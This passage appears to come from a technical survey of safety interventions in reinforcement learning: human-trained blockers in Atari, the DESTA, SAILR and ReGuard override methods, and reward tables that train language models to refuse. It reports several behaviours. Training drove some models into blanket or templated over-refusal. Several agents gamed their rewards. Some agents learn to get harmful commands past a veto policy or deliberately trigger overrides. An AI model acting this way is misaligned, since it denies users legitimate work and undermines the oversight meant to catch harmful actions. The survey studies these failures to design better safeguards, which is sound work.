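The agents in Pong and Space Invaders still learned to play well. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it hadn't been trained with, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe and let all of them master the game. In Space Invaders, a player may deliberately shoot a slit through a barrier and attack from behind it, so blocking those shots could have hurt the agent's performance. It didn't, and the agent didn't appear to use this tactic.

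In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Here the blocker always had to allow the action it rated least likely to be catastrophic, so it could never block every action. An early version failed in situations that the agent found during training, and the agent's death rate rose to one every 500 frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the blocker, which brought the rate down to one every 10,000 frames.

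All three catastrophes were easier to prevent than many real ones, because the agent could avoid them at the last moment. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adapted the 2017 scheme to a puck that must not enter a forbidden area. The scheme worked when the puck could stop at once. It failed when the puck needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed, because by the time an action looked dangerous, blocking it was too late to help. A coding agent can get into the same position if it deletes its backups an hour before it damages the database.

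### The cost of a person's time

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time required by multiplying the seconds per decision, the number of catastrophic examples needed, and the number of frames watched per example. For Pong, this was 0.8 × 120 × 166 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The last number depends on the acting agent. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from an agent that attempted catastrophes this rarely from the start would take about 110 days.

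The penalty on the acting agent makes the blocker harder to train. In Space Invaders, the agent starts at the left of the screen. After the person blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties, and for many episodes it never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that they would need 70 hours to collect examples under those barriers. They solved this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. A designer could similarly start a coding agent in projects where it is likely to try destructive commands.

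### A penalty without a block

The comparison agent received the same kind of penalty, but nothing blocked its actions after an initial period of human blocking. It caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, but its catastrophe rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games. The agents with a blocker learned faster and scored much higher.

The penalty was large enough, at least in Pong and Road Runner, because Saunders and colleagues made it larger than anything the agent could gain afterwards. Let G be the highest return available in an episode and P the penalty. An agent that causes a catastrophe ends up with at most G − P, which is negative if P is greater than G, so avoiding the catastrophe is always better in a game where scores never fall below zero. The researchers took G from the best scores of agents without oversight, and set P above it by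 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. Pong scores can fall to −21, because the player loses a point whenever the opponent scores, but with a margin of 46 a catastrophe still leaves the agent with less than that.

The designer of a reward table has to make the same calculation if allowing a harmful command makes more reward available later. A penalty of 10 for allowing the command is too small if doing so leads to 20 safe commands that earn +1 each and would otherwise never come up.

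#### Why clipping defeated the penalty in Space Invaders

The Space Invaders agent used a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), a method that learns to predict the return from each action. This version counted every reward as +1 or −1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) explain that DQN clips rewards so that the same settings work across games with very different scores. A ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but the agent receives 1. Clipping therefore trains an agent to collect rewards often, whatever their size, and sometimes leads to qualitatively different behaviour.

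It also shrinks every penalty to −1, the same size as the reward for hitting one invader. This agent's discount factor was 0.99, so hits 20 and 40 steps after shooting a barrier are worth 0.82 and 0.67, which together outweigh the penalty for that shot. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO can cancel a large penalty in much the same way, and a designer who looked only at the written reward would miss both effects.

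Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed leaving rewards unclipped and continually rescaling the values the network learns to predict. Saunders and colleagues suggested this as a fix, but warned that learning algorithms may still handle extreme penalties badly. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later technique that compresses large values worked better and became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards.

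### Why catastrophes kept coming back

Clipping can't explain Pong, where the agent received the full penalty. To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the blocked agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone. They considered two explanations. The agent picks its actions partly at random, so it might occasionally pick a bad one by chance. Or continued training might be erasing what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They removed the randomness and the training separately and together, and counted attempted catastrophes per episode:

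| | Training continues | Training stops |
|---|---|---|
| Some randomness in actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while training continued. Stopping the training reduced the rate in both rows, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. The agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept changing after it had mastered the game, ranging from one in a billion to three in ten.

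Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, had already described how this happens. As an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the agent's recent experience. Further training then no longer keeps the predicted value of the catastrophic action low, and the agent can start taking that action again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the agent no longer encounters the penalty.

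They demonstrated the problem with a player on a hill who earns more reward for standing higher but falls off the edge after going too far. A DQN agent quickly learned to stop in time, but with more training it moved uphill from every position and fell. To prevent this, they trained a separate classifier on equal numbers of stored safe and dangerous states to predict whether a catastrophe was near. They then subtracted a penalty proportional to this prediction from the agent's learning target. On the hill, every agent with this classifier stopped falling within 14 runs. In the Atari game Seaquest, the classifier raised the score but left the catastrophe rate about the same.

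The 2017 blocker avoided forgetting because it learned from a fixed set of examples and then stopped training. A veto policy that keeps learning from rewards would lack this protection. If the coding agent stops proposing `git push --force`, the policy no longer gets examples of it and might let the command through when it reappears months later. None of these experiments trained a veto policy by reward, so this is a prediction from how the acting agents behaved. Keeping old harmful commands in the training data would be a simple precaution, although Lipton and colleagues found that training their agent on stored catastrophes more often was not enough by itself.

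### A later attempt to improve the blocker

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to train a better blocker with less human time. Their acting agent first learned to predict the effects of its actions, and planned by comparing random sequences of actions. They expected this agent to visit a wider range of situations than an ordinary one, which would give the blocker better examples.

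The blockers were tested on Island Navigation, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without entering the water. After 1,000 steps of human oversight, the blocker trained with the planning agent caught every bad action in the test set, and 81% of its blocks were correct. The blocker trained with an ordinary agent caught 96% of the bad actions, and 70% of its blocks were correct.

The results after 750 steps show why the share of harm caught is a poor measure by itself. The ordinary agent's blocker caught every bad action, but only 52% of its blocks were correct and its overall accuracy was 55%, which implies that it blocked almost nine out of ten safe actions. It had learned by imitation to veto nearly everything, without any reward for vetoing, probably because it had seen too few examples to tell safe actions from bad ones.

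Prakash and colleagues also counted catastrophes during training, using blockers trained on 1,000 steps:

| | 4×4 grid with fire | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no blocker | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary agent with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planning agent, no blocker | 49 | 100 |
| Planning agent with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planning agent caused far fewer catastrophes even without a blocker, so better blocking accounts for only part of the fall from 54 to 7 and from 157 to 22. Both grids were also tiny, and the method depends on predicting an action's results, which is much harder for a shell command than for a step on a grid.

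## Charging for interventions and judging them by what follows

The Atari blocker learned from a person's decisions about single actions, and its training put no heavy penalty on a wrong block. A veto policy that learns from reward over a whole episode needs an incentive to avoid unnecessary blocks, and credit for preventing harm that would have come many steps later. Researchers have tried to provide both in simulated driving, robot control and online shopping. Their systems also replace a rejected action with another one, which a plain veto doesn't do.

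### A safety agent that pays for each override

Mguni, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *DESTA*, divide the work between two agents that share control of one system. The task agent pursues the ordinary reward. The safety agent sees each action the task agent proposes, and either lets it run or replaces it with an action of its own. If xₜ is the action that actually runs at step t, the two objectives are:

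- for the task agent, maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, xₜ)
- for the safety agent, maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ [−L(sₜ, xₜ) − c·iₜ]

Here R is the task reward and L measures how badly an action breaks the safety constraints. The term iₜ is 1 if the safety agent overrides at step t and 0 if it doesn't, and c is a fixed positive charge.

The safety agent's best possible score is zero, which it gets if no violations occur and it never overrides. An override can offset its charge only by reducing violations. Let A be the expected discounted total of violations and charges from now on if the proposal runs. Let B be the same total if the safety agent replaces the proposal, excluding the charge c for the present override. The safety agent should override when A − B is greater than c. Both totals cover the rest of the episode, so an override also gets credit for preventing later harm.

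In the simplest case, the replacement is harmless and the proposal would do damage H with probability p. Intervening is then worthwhile when p·H > c, or p > c/H, where c is the charge for intervening. This is Chow's rule, with the charge as the penalty for declining and damage measured in units of H.

### A charge that is too low or too high

Suppose a harmful command does damage of 10, and a coding agent proposes three commands:

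| Proposed command | Chance of harm | Expected damage | Charge of 0.005 | Charge of 1 | Charge of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 0.1% | 0.01 | Override | Allow | Allow |
| Delete an old build folder | 2% | 0.2 | Override | Allow | Allow |
| `git push --force` | 40% | 4 | Override | Override | Allow |

With a charge of 0.005, the veto threshold is 0.05%, and the safety agent stops even the tests. With a charge of 5, the threshold is 50%, and the agent allows a command with a 40% chance of erasing a colleague's work. With a charge above 10, it would allow commands that are certain to do damage.

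The right charge depends on what the user loses when a command doesn't run. If a command is worth B to the user, running it is worth B − p·H and stopping it is worth nothing, so charging B for stopping it leads to the right choice. A flat charge works well only if most commands are worth about the same. Otherwise the safety agent is charged as much for stopping `ls` as for stopping a $5,000 database repair.

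The charge for intervening is a trade-off between safety and usefulness, although Mguni and colleagues present the separation of the two objectives as an advantage because the safety agent never gives up safety for task reward. The designer makes this trade-off in advance with one number, and the safety agent has no way to learn that the number is wrong.

#### What happens when a blocked agent keeps trying

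Charging for every override can lead the veto policy to allow a harmful command, a weakness that mirrors that of the veto bonus in the earlier episode example. Suppose the policy can only block, and the coding agent proposes the same harmful command at every step until it runs. The damage is 10, the charge is 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. Blocking forever gives a total discounted penalty of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, while allowing the command on the first attempt gives a penalty of 10. The best policy is therefore to allow it immediately, even though it is certain to do damage and the one-step threshold for blocking is only 10%. Blocking forever is better only if the charge is below 0.5.

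Replacing the action makes this less likely, because the system usually moves to a new state. If the policy can only block, a designer could penalise only the first block of each command. The policy would then need to recognise a reworded version of a command it had already blocked.

### What the DESTA experiments found

The first test was a graph of one-way routes to a goal worth 100, with a penalty of 5 per step. The shortest route crossed a zone where each node had a 50% chance of a safety cost of 100. The expected safety cost of entering one of these nodes was therefore 50, ten times the safety agent's charge of 5 for intervening. DESTA learned the best safe route, which had a return of 70, faster than all six learning methods it was compared with. Those methods tended to take the unsafe shortcut.

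For three of those methods, Mguni and colleagues subtracted a scaled safety cost from the task reward. If the scale is small enough, the shortcut is the best choice under that reward. The comparison shows that DESTA found the safe route, but it is weaker evidence that a single agent with a well-chosen penalty couldn't find it.

They also trained safety agents to supervise fixed task agents, a setup closer to adding a veto policy to an existing coding agent. One task agent was a planner that always took the shortest path, and another had learned from task reward alone. With a safety agent in place, the planner clearly beat the comparison methods, and the reward-trained agent solved the task safely and quickly.

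In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, a violation meant drifting too far sideways. With an intervention charge of 0.5, DESTA had the best score and the lowest safety penalty across five random seeds. In Frozen Lake, a grid with dangerous squares that each carry a penalty of 10, the intervention charge was 0.1. A map of the overrides during 1,000 training episodes shows them clustered near the starting square, where the safety agent steered the task agent right because moving down led to danger.

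That map is the most direct evidence that the charge made overrides selective. The other results are measurements of return and safety cost, which don't show how many overrides were unnecessary. Each environment was tested with only one charge, so the experiments don't show how much a badly chosen charge would hurt.

DESTA's theory covers less than its experiments. The proofs show that the safety agent's learning converges for a given task agent, using a form of Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. In practice, learning those values together with the decision to override was unstable, so Mguni and colleagues trained the override decision as a separate policy with an ordinary learning algorithm. The paper is also inconsistent about the sign of the charge, which matters to anyone reimplementing the method. One passage adds the charge to the reward, which would encourage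 the safety agent to override, while the formal objective and the algorithm subtract it.

### Comparing an action with a safe backup

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, decide when to override by comparing risks, with no charge. Their method, SAILR, needs a backup policy μ that is likely to stay safe from the start of an episode. For a robot, the backup might simply brake. Q̄(s, a) is an estimate of the discounted probability of ending up in an unsafe state if action a runs now and the backup takes over afterwards. Q̄(s, μ) is the same estimate if the backup acts immediately. The backup overrides the proposed action when

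Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

where η is a threshold between 0 and 1. The left-hand side is an advantage, a standard term for how much one action differs in long-run value from what a given policy would do. Here it measures added risk.

Suppose a coding agent is working on a failing disk, and the project has a 60% chance of being lost even if the agent does nothing. A rule that blocks any command with a risk above 20% would block nearly everything, perhaps including a command to copy the files elsewhere. With η at 0.05, the advantage rule allows a command that raises the risk to 61%, as well as any command that lowers it. Elkan recommends using a single baseline, which in this case is what the backup would achieve.

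The rule is weak in long sessions because each step can add a little risk without triggering an override. The bound on the total risk is the backup's risk from the start plus (η + σ)/(1 − γ), where σ allows for errors in the risk estimate. In one experiment η was 0.08 and γ was 0.99, so the added term was at least 8, and a bound above 1 on a probability guarantees nothing. A coding agent could run dozens of commands that each pass the check but together put the project in serious danger.

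### When the best policy is never overridden

SAILR is meant to train an acting agent that stays safe after the override mechanism is removed. Its reward is therefore used to train the acting agent, not the system that decides whether to block.

To train the agent, Wagener and colleagues modify the original decision problem. Actions that the rule allows keep their usual rewards and effects. An action that triggers an override earns a fixed penalty R̃ and ends the agent's episode. In the real system, the backup then takes over and steers to safety, but the agent learns nothing from that part of the run.

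Under three conditions, every optimal policy in the modified problem avoids overrides entirely:

- The penalty R̃ is negative.
- Task rewards are never negative.
- Wherever the rule would override one action, it would allow at least one other.

Wagener and colleagues call a set of overridden actions "partial" if it meets the last condition. Their rule meets this condition whenever η is zero or more and the backup uses only actions the agent could choose itself. The action with the lowest estimated risk can't be riskier than the backup's choice, so its advantage is at most zero and the rule allows it.

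The proof starts with a policy that sometimes proposes an action that triggers an override, and changes it so that it always chooses an allowed action at those points. An override ends the episode with a penalty, so the changed policy's episodes continue where the original's would have ended. The changed policy therefore takes every allowed action at least as often as the original. Since task rewards are never negative, it collects at least as much task reward, and it incurs no penalty. Its return is strictly higher, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

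#### What goes wrong without these conditions

Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 by moving to a state where its only action triggers an override, or 0 by moving somewhere safe. With a penalty of −1 for the override and a discount factor of 0.9, the risky move is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent takes it. Once the override mechanism is removed, the agent enters the unsafe state. A larger penalty fixes this example, but discounting shrinks penalties that arrive later, so even a penalty of −10 is too small if it comes 22 steps after the reward of 1.

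A coding agent could have this problem if the backup is to halt the session and call a person. Halting isn't one of the agent's own commands, so in some situations every command it could run might be riskier than halting. Letting the agent itself stop and ask would restore the condition.

Negative task rewards cause a different problem, because they can give the agent a reason to provoke an override. Suppose each command earns a reward of −0.1 to discourage wasted work, an override ends the session with a penalty of 1, and the agent needs 30 more commands to earn a final reward of 1. Ignoring discounting, the agent gets 1 − 3 = −2 if it carries on and −1 if it provokes an override, so it does better by proposing something dangerous to end the session.

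#### Why the size of the penalty still matters

In the Atari experiments, the penalty had to exceed anything the agent could gain after a catastrophe. Here any negative penalty is enough for a perfectly trained agent, but real agents aren't perfectly trained. If an agent's return in the modified problem is ε below the best possible, removing the override mechanism adds at most ε/|R̃| to its risk, where R̃ is the penalty. With a shortfall of 0.05, a penalty of −1 limits the added risk to 5 percentage points, while a penalty of −0.1 allows up to 50.

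The method also limits how much return the agent can lose to over-blocking. Let P be the discounted probability that the best policy for the original task would trigger an override. The trained agent's return is at most (|R̃| + 1/(1 − γ))·P + ε below that policy's. Suppose γ is 0.99, task rewards are at most 1 per step and the penalty R̃ is −1, so the highest possible return is 100. The loss is then at most 1.01 plus ε when P is 1%, but the limit rises to 50.5 plus ε when P is 50%, because the agent may never learn the strategy that the rule forbids.

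### Experiments with two simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a point-shaped robot and on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner that is a standard test for learning algorithms. The point robot earned reward for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line. The half-cheetah earned reward for speed, and failed if one part of its body left a set range of heights. The comparison methods trained agents under a limit on expected safety cost.

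On the point robot, SAILR did better than the comparison methods on return, safety after training and violations during training. On the half-cheetah, it had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and its performance after training was similar to that of the strongest comparison method.

The half-cheetah results also show why the override rule needs to look ahead. One version checked only whether the next step would take the body outside a slightly narrowed range. It prevented every violation during training, but the agent was consistently unsafe once the override was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this probably happened because in some positions no available action passed the check, so the set of overridden actions wasn't partial. Another version planned 16 steps ahead, and the agent trained with it was consistently safe without the override.

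Raising the penalty made the half-cheetah safer after training and reduced its return, as the bounds predict. Errors in the risk estimate mattered too. On the point robot, one version estimated risk with a simulation that assumed half the robot's true mass. When that version counted only actual violations as unsafe, violations accumulated during training and the agent's performance deteriorated. Counting near misses as partly unsafe made training much safer and more stable. A veto policy for a coding agent could similarly learn from close calls, such as deleting a file that happened to have a backup.

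### What the acting agent learns from an override

DESTA and SAILR give the acting agent different information about an override. In DESTA, Mguni and colleagues store the action that ran and the task reward it earned. If the safety agent replaced `git push --force` with an ordinary push, the acting agent would learn the value of the ordinary push but nothing about the forced push, so it would have no direct reason to stop proposing the forced push. In SAILR, Wagener and colleagues store the rejected action with its penalty, which teaches the agent to stop proposing it.

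Langlois and Everitt, in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), found that whether an agent ignores changes to its actions or tries to avoid them depends on its learning algorithm. A designer who adds a veto policy to an agent that is still learning therefore can't predict the agent's response from the reward table alone. An agent that ignores overrides may keep needing them indefinitely, and one that avoids them might learn to propose safer commands or to get harmful ones past the veto policy.

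### Predicting whether recovery is still possible

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues against guards that only flag and block a language-model agent's actions, because refusing to act is often safe for a coding agent but not for a car heading towards an obstacle. The paper's alternative, ReGuard, adapts the safety filter from control theory. A monitor checks each proposed action, and a recovery policy supplies a replacement when the monitor rejects one.

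The designer first defines a margin ℓ(s), which measures how far the state s is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For a car, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the guard does its best from now on:

V = max over policies of [min over t of ℓ(sₜ)]

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The monitor applies the same test to each proposed action, and the recovery policy takes over only when the action would leave no way to avoid failure.

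This objective is a minimum rather than a sum like an ordinary return, so a guard can't accumulate reward by vetoing repeatedly, which was the exploit in the veto-bonus example. ReGuard also isn't penalized for intervening, so how selective it is depends entirely on how well it predicts which situations it can recover from.

#### Learning from later consequences

For training, Pandya and colleagues use a discounted version of this value that standard learning algorithms can handle:

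Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(s′) + γ·min{ℓ(s′), max Q(z′, a′)}

Here z is the guard's text-based view of the situation, s′ is the state after the action, and the inner maximum is the value of the best next action. Suppose a proposed turn leaves the car 3 metres clear of everything, but every next action has a value of −1. With γ at 0.99, the turn has a value of 0.03 − 0.99 = −0.96, so ReGuard rejects it even though nothing has gone wrong yet. A monitor that learned only from the next state would have classified the turn as safe because of the 3 metres of clearance.

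A coding agent might propose deleting a database backup when a risky migration is scheduled for that night. The database is intact just after the deletion, so a label based on the immediate result would be "safe". If nobody can cancel the migration, deleting the backup removes the last chance to recover, and a guard trained on later consequences should block the deletion. If the guard could still block the migration, it would allow the deletion, because it steps in only at the last safe moment. This gives the agent more freedom, but an error at that moment can't be corrected.

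#### What the driving scores measure

In the main driving test, a language model steered a car past two obstacles at constant speed, using only a text description of the scene. ReGuard was Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, trained further on the outcomes of simulated drives. In this comparison the recovery policies steered at every step, so the results measure how well they drive and don't show how well they supervise another agent.

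| Recovery policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with full access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on single actions, with labels from that controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on single actions, with a language model as judge | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The gap between 77.3% and 44.4% isn't a clean comparison of later consequences with immediate ones, because the policy that scored 44.4% also learned from predictions of future safety, made by a language model. The same training method reached 81.9% with accurate labels, so the language model's judgments were the main problem. ReGuard's advantage is that it did nearly as well without a perfect controller to label its training data, but it needed a simulator that reported real failures, which Pandya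 and colleagues acknowledge is hard to provide in many fields. They also trained ReGuard to reach the goal while avoiding obstacles, which partly explains its high success rate when driving alone.

The monitor's error rates treat "safe" as the positive class. ReGuard's false negative rate of 0.01 means it rejected 1% of the actions from which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe, so it did very little over-blocking. Its true negative rate was only 0.56, which means it passed as safe about 44% of the actions from which its own recovery policy could not avoid failure. ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, so missed harm was a larger problem than over-blocking.

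GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had nearly the opposite fault. It flagged 92% of the actions that led to failure, but it also rejected 94% of those that the best recovery policy could have saved, which is close to a blanket veto. These figures aren't fully comparable because each monitor's true negative rate depends partly on its own recovery policy. GPT-5 is also an old model now.

#### Supervising another agent

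A separate test used the guards as they would work in practice, stepping in only when the monitor rejected an action. For this test, Pandya and colleagues trained one monitor on immediate outcomes, in the style of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model for chat. Its 200,000 training examples were labelled by whether the next state was a failure. When this monitor rejected an action, the simulation stopped.

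That monitor had the lowest failure rate, because a run that stops early can't end in a crash, but its success rate was no higher than that of the agents without a guard. Ranking the guards by failure rate alone would therefore have put the least helpful one first.

Pandya and colleagues then gave this monitor the recovery policy that had scored 81.9% when driving alone. Success still didn't rise much, because the monitor, which looked only one step ahead, raised the alarm too late for the policy to recover. This result is better evidence for learning from later consequences than the 77.3% figure, because the recovery policy drove well by itself. ReGuard had the highest success rate with every agent it supervised.

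The other tests were less conclusive. In an online shop, an agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without extra training. In another driving test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. The success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but ReGuard intervened at 62.1% of steps, and its prompt included the correct steering action.

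### What a replacement does to the veto threshold

Replacing a command can also reduce the reward lost when an intervention is mistaken. Suppose the policy responds to `rm -rf build` by moving the folder to a holding area instead of blocking the deletion. The user gets most of what they wanted, so replacing a safe deletion might earn 0.8, compared with 1 for running it. Under the even reward table, this reduces s from 2 to 0.2 while h stays at 2, so the veto threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09. The policy can then intervene when the chance of harm is only 10%.

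The calculation assumes that the replacement prevents the harm and causes none of its own. Moving the folder meets neither condition if the disk is full and the agent needed the space to save its work. Some commands, such as sending an email, have no obvious replacement beyond saving a draft and asking the user. The choice of replacement also has to take the task into account. A recovery policy that only avoids failure could keep the system safe by never letting it finish, which is why the driving version of ReGuard had a goal to reach.

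## Reward tables for refusing and answering, and why some models end up always refusing

Designers also use reward tables to train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusing corresponds to vetoing a command and answering to allowing it, so the veto threshold formula still applies. However, in the two main studies, one on refusing and one on abstaining, the model declines to give its own answer rather than blocking another agent. A refusal in these experiments also ends the exchange, while a blocked coding agent usually tries something else.

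### Two reward tables for questions about images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A separate language model rated the risk of each question, and the researchers used its ratings to label questions benign, risky or ambiguous. For an ambiguous question, the reference response was an answer followed by a brief safety note. The researchers used versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, and trained each first on example responses and then with GRPO on a hand-written reward.

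The outcome-only table assigns a reward based on the question's label and whether the model refused. The keyword table uses different reward values and adds a term for matching the reference response.

| | Risky question | Benign question | Ambiguous question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only table: refuse | +3 | −1.5 | +2 |
| Outcome-only table: answer | −3 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Keyword table: refuse | +2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
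| Keyword table: answer | −2.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

For a question that is either risky or benign, the outcome-only table gives h = 6 and s = 3, so the threshold is 3/9, or about 0.33. The keyword table gives h = 4.5 and s = 2.5, so the threshold is 2.5/7, or about 0.36. A model that is unsure about a question should therefore behave almost the same under both tables.

The column for ambiguous questions changes much more. Under the outcome-only table, refusing an ambiguous question earns 1.5 more than answering it, whatever the image shows. Yao and colleagues chose these numbers to encourage over-refusal. Under the keyword table, refusing earns 0.7 less than answering.

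The keyword table also halves all its entries and adds 3√c, where c is the share of the reference response's words that appear in the model's response. Suppose a helpful answer to a benign question contains 36% of those words and a refusal contains 4%. The answer earns 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 and the refusal earns −0.75 + 0.6 = −0.15. The gap is 2.45, about twice the 1.25 that the halved entries alone would give. For a risky question, the reference response is a refusal, so the added term favours refusing.

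Both rules also subtract 0.01 per word and 0.3 for very repetitive text, and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words.

### How a judge model measured the failures

Yao and colleagues used a much larger Qwen3-VL model, with 235 billion parameters, as the judge. It received the image, the question, the risk label and the reference response along with the response to be judged. They report several measures:

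- **Reward hacking rate:** the share of the trained model's responses that the judge classified as hacking. This includes needless refusals, short stock refusals and generic answers that ignore the question, but not appropriate refusals of risky questions.
- **Newly rewarded failure rate:** the same share, counting only questions where the training reward scores the response above the one the model gave before reinforcement learning.
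- **Reward-oracle gap:** the average change in the judge's quality score, from 0 to 10, between the model before and after reinforcement learning. A negative number means that responses got worse.
- **Worse rate:** the share of questions on which the quality score fell.
- **Refusal rate and template refusal rate:** the share of responses that contain a refusal, and the share that are refusals of at most 20 tokens.

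The judge comes from the same family as the models it assessed, and the study did not have humans check the judge's labels at scale. The hacking rate also includes behavior other than over-refusal, so a rate of 40% doesn't mean the model wrongly refused 40% of questions.

### Hacking rates by table, size and ambiguity

These hacking rates come from training and testing on only risky and benign questions. The evidence table, explained below, adds rewards for mentioning what is in the image.

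| Model size | Outcome-only table | Keyword table | Evidence table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but increasing model size didn't eliminate the problem with the outcome-only table. After reinforcement learning with that table, the 32-billion-parameter model gave worse responses than before on 54.9% of questions, and its average quality score fell by 0.64. The smallest model's average fell by 0.98 while its training reward rose. With the keyword table, the average improved slightly at every model size, although between 26.4% and 41.7% of responses got worse.

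The newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall hacking rate for the smallest and largest models under both tables, so responses that gained reward were more likely than average to be failures. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures. This is plausible, but the measure doesn't account for whether the earlier response to the same question was already a failure.

Adding ambiguous questions to the training and test sets raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only table, and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the keyword table. Refusal rates also rose, especially under the outcome-only table. The larger test set had 512 questions, of which 182 were ambiguous. If the outcome-only hacking rate on the other questions stayed at 42.6%, it must have been about 58% on the ambiguous ones.

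#### Why the two changes can't be separated

The keyword table's better results may be due to its ambiguous column, which no longer rewards refusing. Every run that changed that column also added the keyword term, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

In the runs without ambiguous questions, the ambiguous column had no effect, yet the smallest model's hacking rate still fell by 17.1 percentage points. This fall must come from the keyword term, the halving or the small changes to the other two columns. With ambiguous questions included, the rate fell by 17.5 points, only slightly more. For the 4-billion model, the falls were 16.6 points without ambiguous questions and 19.4 with them. The column may therefore have mattered less than the keyword term, but showing this would take a run with the new column and no keyword term.

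#### Two possible causes of failures on clear questions

The outcome-only table rewards the right decision on every clear question, so its ambiguous column can't explain a hacking rate of 42.6% there. One possible cause is the mix of training questions. Of the 649 questions, 234 (36%) were risky, just above the threshold of 0.33. A model that couldn't distinguish risky questions from benign ones would earn an average of +0.12 by refusing everything and −0.12 by answering everything. Judging every question correctly would earn about 2.04, so the best policy is still to discriminate, but the rewards favor refusal when a model discriminates poorly.

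The length penalty may also explain why some models end up always refusing. When all eight responses in a GRPO group make the same decision, they may differ only in length. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns a reward difference of a few hundredths of a point into a full-sized training signal in favour of the shorter response. The keyword term would counteract this by rewarding content from the reference answer. Yao and colleagues tested neither explanation.

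### Rewarding evidence and rewarding one phrase

The evidence table includes everything in the keyword table and adds a check on the response's description of the image. A separate model listed about 19 visible objects and actions for each training image. The reward rises with the share of this list that the response mentions, and falls with the share of the response's words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response.

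At every size, the hacking rate was 2.2 to 3.4 points higher than under the keyword table. Yao and colleagues think the models collected the bonus by naming objects without using them in their reasoning. The increase is consistent, but 2.2 points is only about seven of the 320 test questions.

In a separate experiment on reading charts, a language model checked whether each response was grounded in the image, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that a reliable check helps, while an unreliable one hurts. But the experiment changed both the task and the method of checking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check.

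A stress test used a reward rule that ignored the question's risk. The rule gave +5 for the exact response "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", +1 for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for long responses. The best policy under this rule is to give that exact refusal to every question.

GRPO produced hacking rates of 48% to 53% across three model sizes. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, produced 67% to 68%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. But GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward, and training lasted only two passes through 500 examples. Its lower hacking rate may mean only that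 it hadn't finished learning the rule.

### When the best policy is to answer but training ends in refusal

A model that always refuses in the stress test has learned the policy that earns the most reward. But models can also end up always refusing when the best policy is to answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to move through mazes. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, 0.4 for retreating to a safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. Every maze had a solution, so the best policy was to solve it. Within a few training steps, the network was retreating every time, under both GRPO and RLOO.

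The result depended heavily on the reward for retreating. With RLOO, the network almost entirely stopped retreating at a reward of 0.1, kept some success at 0.2, and always retreated at every tested value from 0.3 upwards. The effect of the reward depended on how it compared with what the network could achieve at the time, not with what it could have learned to achieve.

#### How hard questions silence easy ones

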